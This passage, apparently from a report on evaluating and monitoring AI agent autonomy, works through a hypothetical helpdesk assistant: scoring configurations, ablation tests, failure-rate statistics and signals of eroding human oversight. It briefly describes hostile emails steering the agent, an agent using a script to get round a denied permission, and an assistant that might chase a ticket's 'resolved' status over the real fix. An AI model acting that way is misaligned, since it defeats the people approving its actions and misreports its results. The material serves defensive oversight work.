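Cihon and colleagues tried the method on ten AutoGen applications. Three researchers scored each one and then settled on a consensus:

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human-in-the-loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

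Seven of the ten applications never consulted a user, and eight could run arbitrary code. The applications are popular open-source projects, several of them platforms for building other agents, so these proportions are weak evidence about systems inside companies. The paper's text says that no application scored in the lower category for observability, but its results table puts five in the lower category and none in the higher one.

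The last column is Fleiss' kappa, written κ, which measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across all five attributes, κ was 0.64, which researchers conventionally call substantial.

Agreement was lowest for actions, which Cihon and colleagues attribute to how developers extend AutoGen. A developer can write custom tools or bring in a second framework, and neither has to appear in the setting that the rater checks. The helpdesk's reset tool would be such a custom function, and a rater would have to read its code to learn that it can also change permissions.

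The formula for κ probably accounts for some of the gap, because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. If eight applications in ten belong at one level and two at another, two raters guessing in those proportions would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The orchestration scores are more evenly spread, so guessing would produce agreement only 38% of the time. If the individual scores were spread like the consensus ones, the κ values imply that raters agreed almost as often on actions (about 78% of comparisons) as on orchestration (80%). With only ten applications, one or two disputed cases could also shift κ considerably.

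Later evidence suggests that people classify actions more consistently when they look at one tool at a time. Stein, who also worked on the AutoGen study, had 14 experts check how a language model had sorted tools into perception, reasoning and action. They agreed with the model 81% of the time (κ = 0.7). Agreement was lower on whether a tool reaches a narrow or an open-ended environment (κ = 0.3). These results give reviewers a reason to list every tool and classify each one separately before scoring the whole system.

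### Scoring the helpdesk assistant

Suppose the IT team wrote the helpdesk assistant in AutoGen and runs it in a Docker container with no browser settings. The chat window shows employees each step, and the scaffold keeps logs. The second assistant, which arrives with change 8, runs its scripts directly on company machines, and the reviewer reads its code too. The scores would be:

| Attribute | Version 0 | Version 4 | Version 6 | Version 8 |
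|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Lower | Middle | Middle | Higher |
| Environment | Lower | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Orchestration | Lower | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Human-in-the-loop | Lower | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Observability | Lower | Lower | Lower | Middle |

The method clearly detects change 6, because the human-input setting goes from ALWAYS to NEVER. This is a strength, since auto-approval leaves no trace in permission grants or network traffic. The method also detects change 5, because a loop that retries until the ticket is resolved has no limit on rounds. With a limit of three attempts, orchestration would score at the middle level.

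The actions score is higher by version 4 because of change 1, when the assistant gained a tool for searching old tickets, not because of the reset tool. The middle level covers any specific tool set up in advance, whether it reads a ticket or changes who can open a folder. The reset tool therefore doesn't change any score, even though change 4 is where the assistant crosses the line set by its baseline.

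Changes 2 and 3 also don't change the scores, because none of the five attributes covers saved notes and the directory is just another tool. Change 7 lets a stranger's email start the assistant, but the method has no setting for what starts a system. Observability does drop, because people who email the helpdesk no longer see the chat window and only the logs remain. A reviewer would learn that fewer people are watching, but not that outsiders can now give instructions.

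Three levels per attribute are too coarse for comparing versions of one system, so the individual settings are more useful. A company could store all five sets of settings with its approved baseline, along with a list of tools and triggers, and have a program report any changes. It would then use the scores mainly to compare many systems and decide which to examine first.

### What code inspection misses

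A system can have effects outside the environment its code describes. The helpdesk assistant keeps the lowest environment score through version 6 because it runs in a container, but its reset tool sends requests to the company's account system, which is outside the container. Cihon and colleagues had the same difficulty with applications that looked confined but could sometimes reach other systems through such requests.

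Systems made of several agents are also hard to score. Two of the ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each had one sub-agent that consulted a person, while the sub-agents doing the work did not. Under the scoring rules, such a mixture belongs at the middle level, but the raters' consensus put Dream Team at the higher level and GraphRAG at the lower one. The raters may have had good reasons, such as how much the person contributes in each, but a company using the scores would see two similar arrangements at opposite ends of the scale. Scoring each sub-agent separately would avoid this problem. For version 8 of the helpdesk assistant, it would also show whether anyone approves the second assistant's scripts.

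None of the three values of AutoGen's human-input setting lets the team require approval only for certain kinds of action, which is also a limitation. To restore the approval click for permission changes only, the team would have to write that rule in its own code. A rater who checked only the setting would miss the improvement.

The software from Wang, Hou and colleagues automates part of this reading. It draws the paths from input to effect and identifies an agent's tools, memory, hand-offs and approval steps, but it does not assign levels of autonomy. In a test on 60 programs, it found 60 approval steps and similar controls, while two existing tools found none. It took about 14 seconds for a typical program, fast enough for a company to run it on every new version.

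People still need to check the software's reports. When Wang, Hou and colleagues checked 100 of the risky paths it reported, 73 were real vulnerabilities. Most of the false alarms were real paths that led to something fairly harmless, such as a read-only database query. They also checked 100 agents with powerful tools that the software had passed as safe, and found nine risks. The software had missed these partly because developers had wrapped commands in their own code or attached tools while the program was running. The software does not support AutoGen, so it could not read the helpdesk assistant's code.

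Comparable tools can produce long inventories that omit the agents. On a sample of 100 agent programs, one product listed 3,615 items, mostly models and software packages, but no agents, tools or prompts. A company choosing such a product should first test it on a system whose tools and approval steps the company already knows.

Even a perfect reading of the code misses behavior that appears only when the system runs. The code shows that the helpdesk assistant can retry without limit, but not whether it usually stops after two attempts or goes on to try an unexpected permission change. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) therefore adds runtime records to the inventory, including what the agent wrote to memory and which tools it called.

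## Testing the assembled system

Somebody has to run the helpdesk assistant to learn how it behaves. The company may already have its supplier's test results, but these cover only the model. They might show that the model advises against giving strangers access to folders, but not whether the assistant would give them access, because the model on its own has no folders to open and receives none of version 8's old tickets, saved notes or tool results.

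### How much a scaffold changes results

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects published results on techniques that improve a finished model, such as giving it a browser or putting it in an agent loop. The paper compares these techniques on one scale by estimating by what factor developers would have had to increase the computing power used in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power *C* and given a browser matches a model trained with *C′* and no browser, the browser's "compute-equivalent gain" is *C′*/*C*.

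Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Training a model to use a browser gave a gain of more than 13 on one question-answering test, for about 0.01% of the original training cost. They ran no experiments of their own and did not have high confidence in any single estimate, and each gain applied only to particular tasks.

More recent studies give one model the same tasks in several scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from the GAIA benchmark. *SpatialBench* (2025) tested agents on the analysis of biological data, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) includes a small test on customer service for a retailer. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gathered coding results. The largest differences were substantial:

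| Source | Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace, harder questions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% |
| *SpatialBench* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.4% | 61.7% |
| *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* | GPT-4o | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% |

Starace's 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault at the model's provider. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The lowest-scoring scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the gap reflects tools as well as the arrangement of steps. The customer-service test used only 15 tasks per scaffold, so its difference amounts to four tasks.

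Other studies found much smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. The scaffold had more effect on efficiency, with one model using twice as much text per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026) similarly found modest differences between scaffolds in the quality of investment-banking work, but large differences in running time.

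The type of task accounts for some of the disagreement. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models ranked under different scaffolds. The reliability score ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing research, though the lower figure is very uncertain. Changing the scaffold could also change which tasks a model solved without changing its overall score. The helpdesk system could therefore start mishandling permission changes while its average score stayed the same.

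These studies also mostly compare scaffolds that already have tools and a loop. The helpdesk team started with neither, so small differences between those scaffolds are weak evidence that its additions matter little. The team also cannot assume that the scaffold matters less with better models. The survey's coding results varied less for newer models, but Starace predicted the same pattern and did not find it. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model had the largest gap.

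Adding a scaffold can also change a model's safety scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models alone and in three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers on bias, truthfulness, flattery and unnecessary refusals. Two scaffolds lowered the overall score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model and merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. This scaffold often dropped the multiple-choice options when it split the question.

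The averages concealed opposite effects on different models. On the same questions about flattery, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. These benchmarks also score answers rather than actions, so even a model whose score never changed might alter the wrong account once it had a tool for editing accounts.

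### Removing one component at a time

The helpdesk could test its assistant in three stages, using a copy connected to simulated accounts and mailboxes:

1. Run the deployed configuration on a fixed set of tickets, with the real prompts, tools, memory and approval settings. Include emails from outsiders who ask for things they should not get.
2. Remove one component, run the same tickets again, put it back, and repeat with the next.
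3. Remove selected pairs of components together.

When a tester switches a component on or off, everything else should stay the same. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents, keeps the model, loop, scoring and number of attempts fixed while it switches tools, stored skills or memory on and off, and it changes the prompt to match. If the helpdesk's tester removed the reset tool but left its description in the prompt, the model might keep trying to call it, and the test would measure a broken system.

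Some tickets should depend on earlier ones, because unrelated tickets would not reveal how much the system relies on its memory of earlier work. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment on linked tasks spread over several sessions. Replacing an agent's active memory with one long prompt cut task completion from over 80% to about 45%.

The tester should then compare the two versions ticket by ticket. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, explains that matched comparisons give a more precise estimate than two separate averages because the same items tend to be hard for both versions. Even so, a removal test may show that a component matters without showing which component matters most. In *YouRA* (2026), removing any of four components from a research agent lowered its score, but the drops were too uncertain to rank.

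### Choosing among 256 configurations

Each of the eight components can be present or absent, which gives 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 configurations. Testing all of them on 300 tickets each would take 76,800 runs. A quarter of the configurations are duplicates, because auto-approval does nothing when the reset tool is missing. Testing only the complete system and the eight versions with one component removed takes 2,700 runs, and adding the 28 versions with two components removed raises the total to 11,100.

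Removing one component at a time works well when a harmful effect needs several components at once. For example, removing any one of the email trigger, the reset tool and auto-approval from version 7 closes the path from an outsider's email to an account, so the tester will notice all three.

Single removals can fail when one component can substitute for another. Suppose the second assistant's scripts can also reach the account system, and a test of version 8 gives these invented results:

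| Configuration | Hostile emails that alter an account |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 20% |
| Without the reset tool | 18% |
| Without the second assistant | 17% |
| Without either | 0% |

Removing one component lowers the rate by 2 points and removing the other lowers it by 3, so neither looks important. But removing both lowers it by 20. The extra 15 points, 20 − (2 + 3), come from the interaction between the components, which removing them one at a time doesn't measure.

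Adding each component to version 0 separately has the opposite weakness. It can reveal either route to the accounts if the tester supplies the rest of the path, but it misses the combined effect in version 7 because none of the three components produces it alone.

The best pairs to test are therefore components that could provide two routes to the same result:

| Remove together | What either component might do alone |
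|---|---|
| Reset tool and second assistant (4 and 8) | Alter an account |
| Ticket search and directory (1 and 3) | Supply a manager's phone number |
| Ticket search and memory (1 and 2) | Bring an outsider's instructions into a later task |
| Retry loop and email trigger (5 and 7) | Give an outsider more than one attempt |

With these four pairs, the plan covers 13 configurations in 3,900 runs. If a few components seem especially likely to interact, the tester can try every combination of them. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested every combination for an agent with three tools, which took only eight configurations.

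In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components on a question-answering benchmark. With a small model, adding reasoning instructions to an agent that had only tools lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.217. Adding the same instructions to an agent that also had planning and self-review raised its score from 0.160 to 0.254.

But a formula that gave each component a fixed effect explained about 92% of the variation between combinations, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. Liu also states that adding components one at a time would stop improving the score at 22% on a mathematics benchmark where the best combination scored 43%. The paper's results contradict this, because tools plus self-review scored 33%, so a tester would have kept adding components.

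Removing one component at a time may be enough to test average performance. Removing two at a time matters more when testing for a harmful effect, because a second route can keep that effect possible after the team thinks it has eliminated it.

### Changing what the assistant's actions lead to

The helpdesk could apply Kenton and colleagues' causal definition of an agent by changing which repair works and checking whether the assistant adapts.

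Suppose the simulated account system offers two repairs for an employee who cannot open a folder, a password reset and a permission change. Normally, the reset works on 90% of the test tickets and the permission change on the other 10%. The experiment has four parts:

1. Run the assistant under normal conditions, and record which repair it tries first and what it tries next.
2. Swap the success rates and let the assistant see the true result of each repair.
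3. Swap the rates but make the tools report the results they would have given before the swap.
4. Repeat the second part without the retry loop, then without memory.

The third part is a control, because a system cannot adapt to a change it has no way of noticing. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that a system can learn about before it settles on a policy from changes that it cannot. If the assistant still behaves differently in the third part, the cause is chance or a clue the tester failed to hide.

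In the second part, the retry loop should let the assistant switch repairs within a ticket, and memory should let it choose better on later tickets. For instance, it might try the reset first on 85 of 100 tickets under normal conditions and on 30 of 100 once it has had time to learn about the swap. If the second figure stayed near 85 with memory removed, that would be good evidence that the assistant needs its saved notes to adapt from one ticket to the next. This experiment could therefore reveal the effect of Change 2, which did not affect the scores based on code.

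The method can also help identify what the assistant is trying to achieve. Change 5 added an instruction to retry until the ticket is resolved. The tester could change one action so that it marks the ticket "resolved" but leaves the folder closed. If the assistant came to prefer that action, it would be pursuing the ticket's status instead of the employee's access.

A negative result is harder to interpret because the model has probably learned in training that some repairs usually work, so it may need many failures before it tries a different approach.

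### Measuring effort towards a goal

A system may be able to adapt but make little use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

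A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate a single block's height, then calculated how tall its towers would be if it used that skill fully. For example, if random towers averaged 14 cm, the model's towers averaged 17 cm, and full use of the skill would give 18 cm, the model's score would be (17 − 14)/(18 − 14) = 0.75.

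Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. An encouraging prompt helped, but not enough to close the gap. The study used models available in early 2025, without elaborate scaffolds, and only in a world of blocks. It measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt, not towards any other goals a model might have. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) goes further by altering the environment, setting several goals at once and examining the model's internal representations alongside its actions.

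The helpdesk could test diagnosis, choice of repair and execution separately, then compare the results with performance on whole tickets. A low score on whole tickets would not be reassuring if the assistant did well on the separate steps, because it would mean the assistant already has abilities it isn't using. A new prompt or model might bring them out without any new tool.

### What task length says about autonomy

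The time horizon is a widely used measure of AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task on which it should succeed half the time. Length is measured by the time a human expert would need. The model usually finishes much faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it can work alone for two hours.

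The time horizon measures competence. At the helpdesk, change 6 removed a human decision without making the model any better at repairs, so the change would barely affect the time horizon. A model's time horizon also doesn't determine how much supervision it has, so even a model with a ten-minute horizon could run unsupervised all night.

A horizon of several hours does not make it safe to delegate tasks of that length. METR (2026) points out that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%. Horizons also differ between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

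Re-analyses support the overall trend in time horizons more strongly than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% under alternative assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human task times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

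*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and progress continued. Models did less well where success depended on judgement. For example, METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

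Helpdesk tickets often call for judgement about who is asking and why, so a horizon based on software tasks is a poor guide to how the assistant will handle them. The measure is more useful as a warning, because a switch to a model with a much longer horizon is a reason to repeat the tests.

### How many trials a rare behaviour needs

Suppose the assistant handles 300 test emails and never gives a stranger access. If the true rate of this failure is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

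*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 trials, the limit is about 1%. A helpdesk that receives 200 such emails a day could still give access to two strangers daily. Lower limits require many more trials:

| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

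Repeating a ticket provides less evidence than trying a new one. METR found that, among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the tester runs 30 tickets ten times each, and the ticket alone determines whether the assistant fails, the 300 runs provide only as much evidence as 30 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is almost 10%.

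The calculation also assumes that the test emails resemble the real ones, but an attacker can keep changing an email until it works. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester should therefore have someone search for emails that succeed. If the company cannot accept an effect even once, removing the permission that allows it offers better protection than a larger test.

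Rare failures also make removal tests less informative. If the complete system fails on three of 300 tickets and the version without memory fails on none, the difference may be due to memory or to chance. Even if memory had no effect, three differing results would all favour the version without memory one time in eight. The tester can get a clearer answer by adding more tickets of the kind that caused the failures.

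### Stronger scaffolds and old track records

A test may underestimate what a system can do if someone later builds a better scaffold. Starace's results show that a tester who used only the standard scaffold would have underestimated Claude Opus 4.7.

A simple scaffold is not always weaker. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. METR repeatedly resampled the results at random and estimated time horizons from each resample. Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples for Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison covered only two models, and METR's tasks involve no human input, whereas people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively.

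Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", applying protections before a model reaches the capability level considered dangerous. The right size for the buffer is unclear. On GAIA's harder questions, the gap between Starace's best and worst scaffolds ranged from 6 to 28 points, depending on the model.

A company testing its own assistant has an easier task because it controls the scaffold and can often guess what the team will add next. Before approving version 4, for example, it could also test that version with a retry loop and auto-approval. If the results were unacceptable, it could approve version 4 on the condition that neither feature is added.

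A long record of good performance is also limited evidence, because it reflects the model, prompts and scaffold revision running at the time. Jarmak advises expanding an agent's authority separately for each class of action, without counting evidence from one class towards another. Under this approach, a thousand correct password resets would not justify automatic permission changes.

Running the old and new revisions on the same tickets and comparing their actions is more practical than restarting the tests after every corrected typo. If the revisions act identically on 300 varied, representative tickets, the new one could still act differently on about 1% of such tickets. That may be acceptable for a small prompt change when staff can easily undo a mistake, but not for change 7, which needs new test tickets.

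## Monitoring how autonomy grows in use

A system can become more autonomous after launch even if nobody changes its code, prompt or settings. In version 5 of the helpdesk assistant, an employee must click to approve each repair. The employee may read every proposal in the first month but, after hundreds of sensible ones, click without reading by the sixth. The assistant is then deciding which repairs happen, though its configuration still matches the record and repeating the tests would give the same results. The company can notice the change only by monitoring how people use the system.

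### What happens as users gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. The API covers a much wider variety of agents, but the researchers could examine only one tool call at a time. For privacy reasons, they had Claude classify the conversations and did not read them.

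In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Three measures changed substantially:

| Measure | Start of the comparison | End of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
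| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so a company that tracked only typical runs would have missed the growth. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that new users may have changed the mix of turns, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

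Claude scored 998,481 API tool calls for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores within groups of similar calls. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while calls that traded cryptocurrency averaged 2.2 and 7.7. Few groups scored high on both. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement was less common when the goal was complex (67%) than when it was very simple (87%). The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none.

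### Whether people are still watching

The rise in auto-approval could mean that oversight is eroding, because users no longer see each action before it happens. Anthropic favours the more reassuring explanation that new users check every action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

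The interruption figures are weaker evidence of active monitoring than they seem. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a sample of interruptions. In 17% of them, Claude was slow, stuck or excessive, and in another 7% the user had received enough help. The averages also don't show whether the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. The experience figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February was a very heavy user. Such people may have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been changing a default they never wanted.

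Choosing between the two explanations requires knowing how many bad actions people miss. Anthropic tested this in a later experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, and these low stakes might explain why they caught so few dangerous commands, but they don't easily explain why the rate fell during a session. Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing manual approval with its automated check.

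Code review shows a similar pattern over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, and the agents' submissions did not get smaller. Yu and colleagues consider habit a better explanation than justified trust, but they had no direct measure of code quality and cannot rule out that the agents improved.

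Someone can also be careful about one kind of check and careless about another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so it is better evidence that the gap exists than of its size. Claude Code users behave similarly. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests.

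Data from outside Anthropic gives some support to the idea of active monitoring. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. This rate was stable over time. Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. However, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all of the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Code from those sessions introduced security vulnerabilities at 3.8 times the rate of code written by people.

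These studies suggest that people continue to judge results but pay less attention to individual actions. That may be reasonable in programming, because a developer can test code and discard it before release. But at the helpdesk, a permission change takes effect immediately, so an employee who objects afterwards cannot prevent it.

### More work for each human decision

Other data from 2026 shows people supervising more work at once. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each prompt led to about ten actions on average. The average was about five for people who seemed new to the subject of the task and twelve for experts. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

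In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that more than 10% of users of OpenAI's Codex ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Between March and June 2026, the share of weekly users who invoked skills, which are reusable sets of instructions and tools, rose from 5.4% to 26.6%. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in a day, the equivalent of about three agents running nonstop. Nobody can closely follow that much work, and a measure based on the length of single turns would not detect it.

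A supplier can also raise a system's autonomy by changing a default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans started with the automated check instead of manual approval, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. The share of unattended actions at a company on one of these plans could have jumped without anyone there making a decision. The change also makes later figures harder to interpret, because a session without manual approval is no longer evidence that the user chose to trust the agent. Even before the change, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

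### Signals worth logging

A company can monitor changes like these with seven signals:

| Signal | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Actions no human saw | Share of actions that take effect before anyone looks at them | A person may click without reading |
| Runs started without a person | Share of runs that begin with an email, a schedule or another program | One long run can do more than many short ones |
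| Irreversible actions | Number per week, by type | Undoing a permission change does not recover files that someone has already copied |
| Override rate | Share of reviewed proposals that people reject or edit | It falls if the system improves, but also if reviewers stop reading |
| Reviewers' response times | Time between opening a request and deciding on it | Time spent in a queue can hide a hasty decision |
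| New tools used | First use of a tool, or of a familiar tool on a new system | A tool that runs scripts can do new things without appearing new |
| Depth of delegation | Number of hand-offs between the original request and the action | Hand-offs go uncounted if the second agent keeps separate logs |

At the helpdesk, change 6 would sharply raise the share of actions no human saw, change 7 would raise the share of runs started without a person, and change 8 would add a level of delegation. If an employee at version 5 stopped reading, only the override rate and response times would change. IMDA recommends tracking both, along with reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's. It warns that a low override rate may mean people are approving automatically, and that short response times may mean fatigue or too much trust in the system.

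In Yu and colleagues' study, code reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the second, while they left fewer comments. The most likely explanation is that submissions waited longer in a queue and then received less attention. The helpdesk should therefore start timing when an employee opens a proposal, not when the assistant sends it, so that time in the queue isn't counted.

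The company should also calculate each signal separately for each type of action, because Jarmak warns that a stable total can hide opposite trends. Suppose employees review 900 password resets and 100 permission changes a week:

| | Overrides in January | Overrides in June |
|---|---|---|
| Password resets | 18 of 900 (2%) | 26 of 900 (2.9%) |
| Permission changes | 10 of 100 (10%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
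| Total | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |

The total is unchanged, although employees have almost stopped questioning the more dangerous action. Jarmak also recommends comparing approvals with later outcomes. If people approve more proposals unedited, but staff also have to reverse more of the resulting actions, the approvals are not evidence that the assistant should have more authority.

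The log should include proposals that people reject or the assistant abandons, since a record of only completed actions makes the system look more reliable than it is. Rejections are also worth following up. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for another route after someone denies a request. If an employee refuses a permission change and the assistant then uses a script to achieve the same result, only a log that contains both events will reveal the workaround.

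Even someone who reads an approval request carefully may not understand what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The helpdesk's log should therefore record both the text the employee saw and the action that followed.

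A more direct check, modeled on Anthropic's experiment, is to occasionally show reviewers a request they should refuse, with the action disabled. If reviewers approve most of these requests, their approval offers little protection, whatever the other signals show.

### Detecting slow drift

Most of these signals change gradually, so a simple alarm can miss them. Suppose the approval window at version 5 has a box marked "don't ask me again", and a few more employees tick it each week, so that the share of repairs that nobody sees starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point a week. An alarm that goes off when the share rises by 5 points in a week will never fire, even though the share will reach 62% after a year.

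This rate of growth is realistic. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code users on the command line had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. The share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

A cumulative sum, often called CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they become noticeable:

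*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + deviation from baseline − *k*)

Here *S*<sub>*t*</sub> is the running total in week *t*, and the deviation is how far that week's share is above the baseline. The allowance *k* is subtracted each week so that small fluctuations do not build up. The maximum keeps the total from going below zero, so a quiet period cannot offset a later rise. With *k* = 1 and an alarm above 8, the helpdesk would get these results:

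| Week | Unattended repairs | Change since last week | Deviation from baseline | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 13% | 1 | 3 | 1 + 3 − 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 14% | 1 | 4 | 3 + 4 − 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 15% | 1 | 5 | 6 + 5 − 1 | 10 |

The alarm fires in week five only because the baseline stays fixed. If the company instead compared each week with the one before, every deviation would be 1, the allowance would cancel it, and the total would never rise above zero.

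An alarm set 5 points above the baseline would catch this steady rise just as quickly, because the share reaches 15% in week five. The cumulative sum has a clearer advantage when a small increase persists. If the share rose to 13% and stayed there, it would never trigger that alarm, but the sum would grow by 2 each week and pass 8 in week five.

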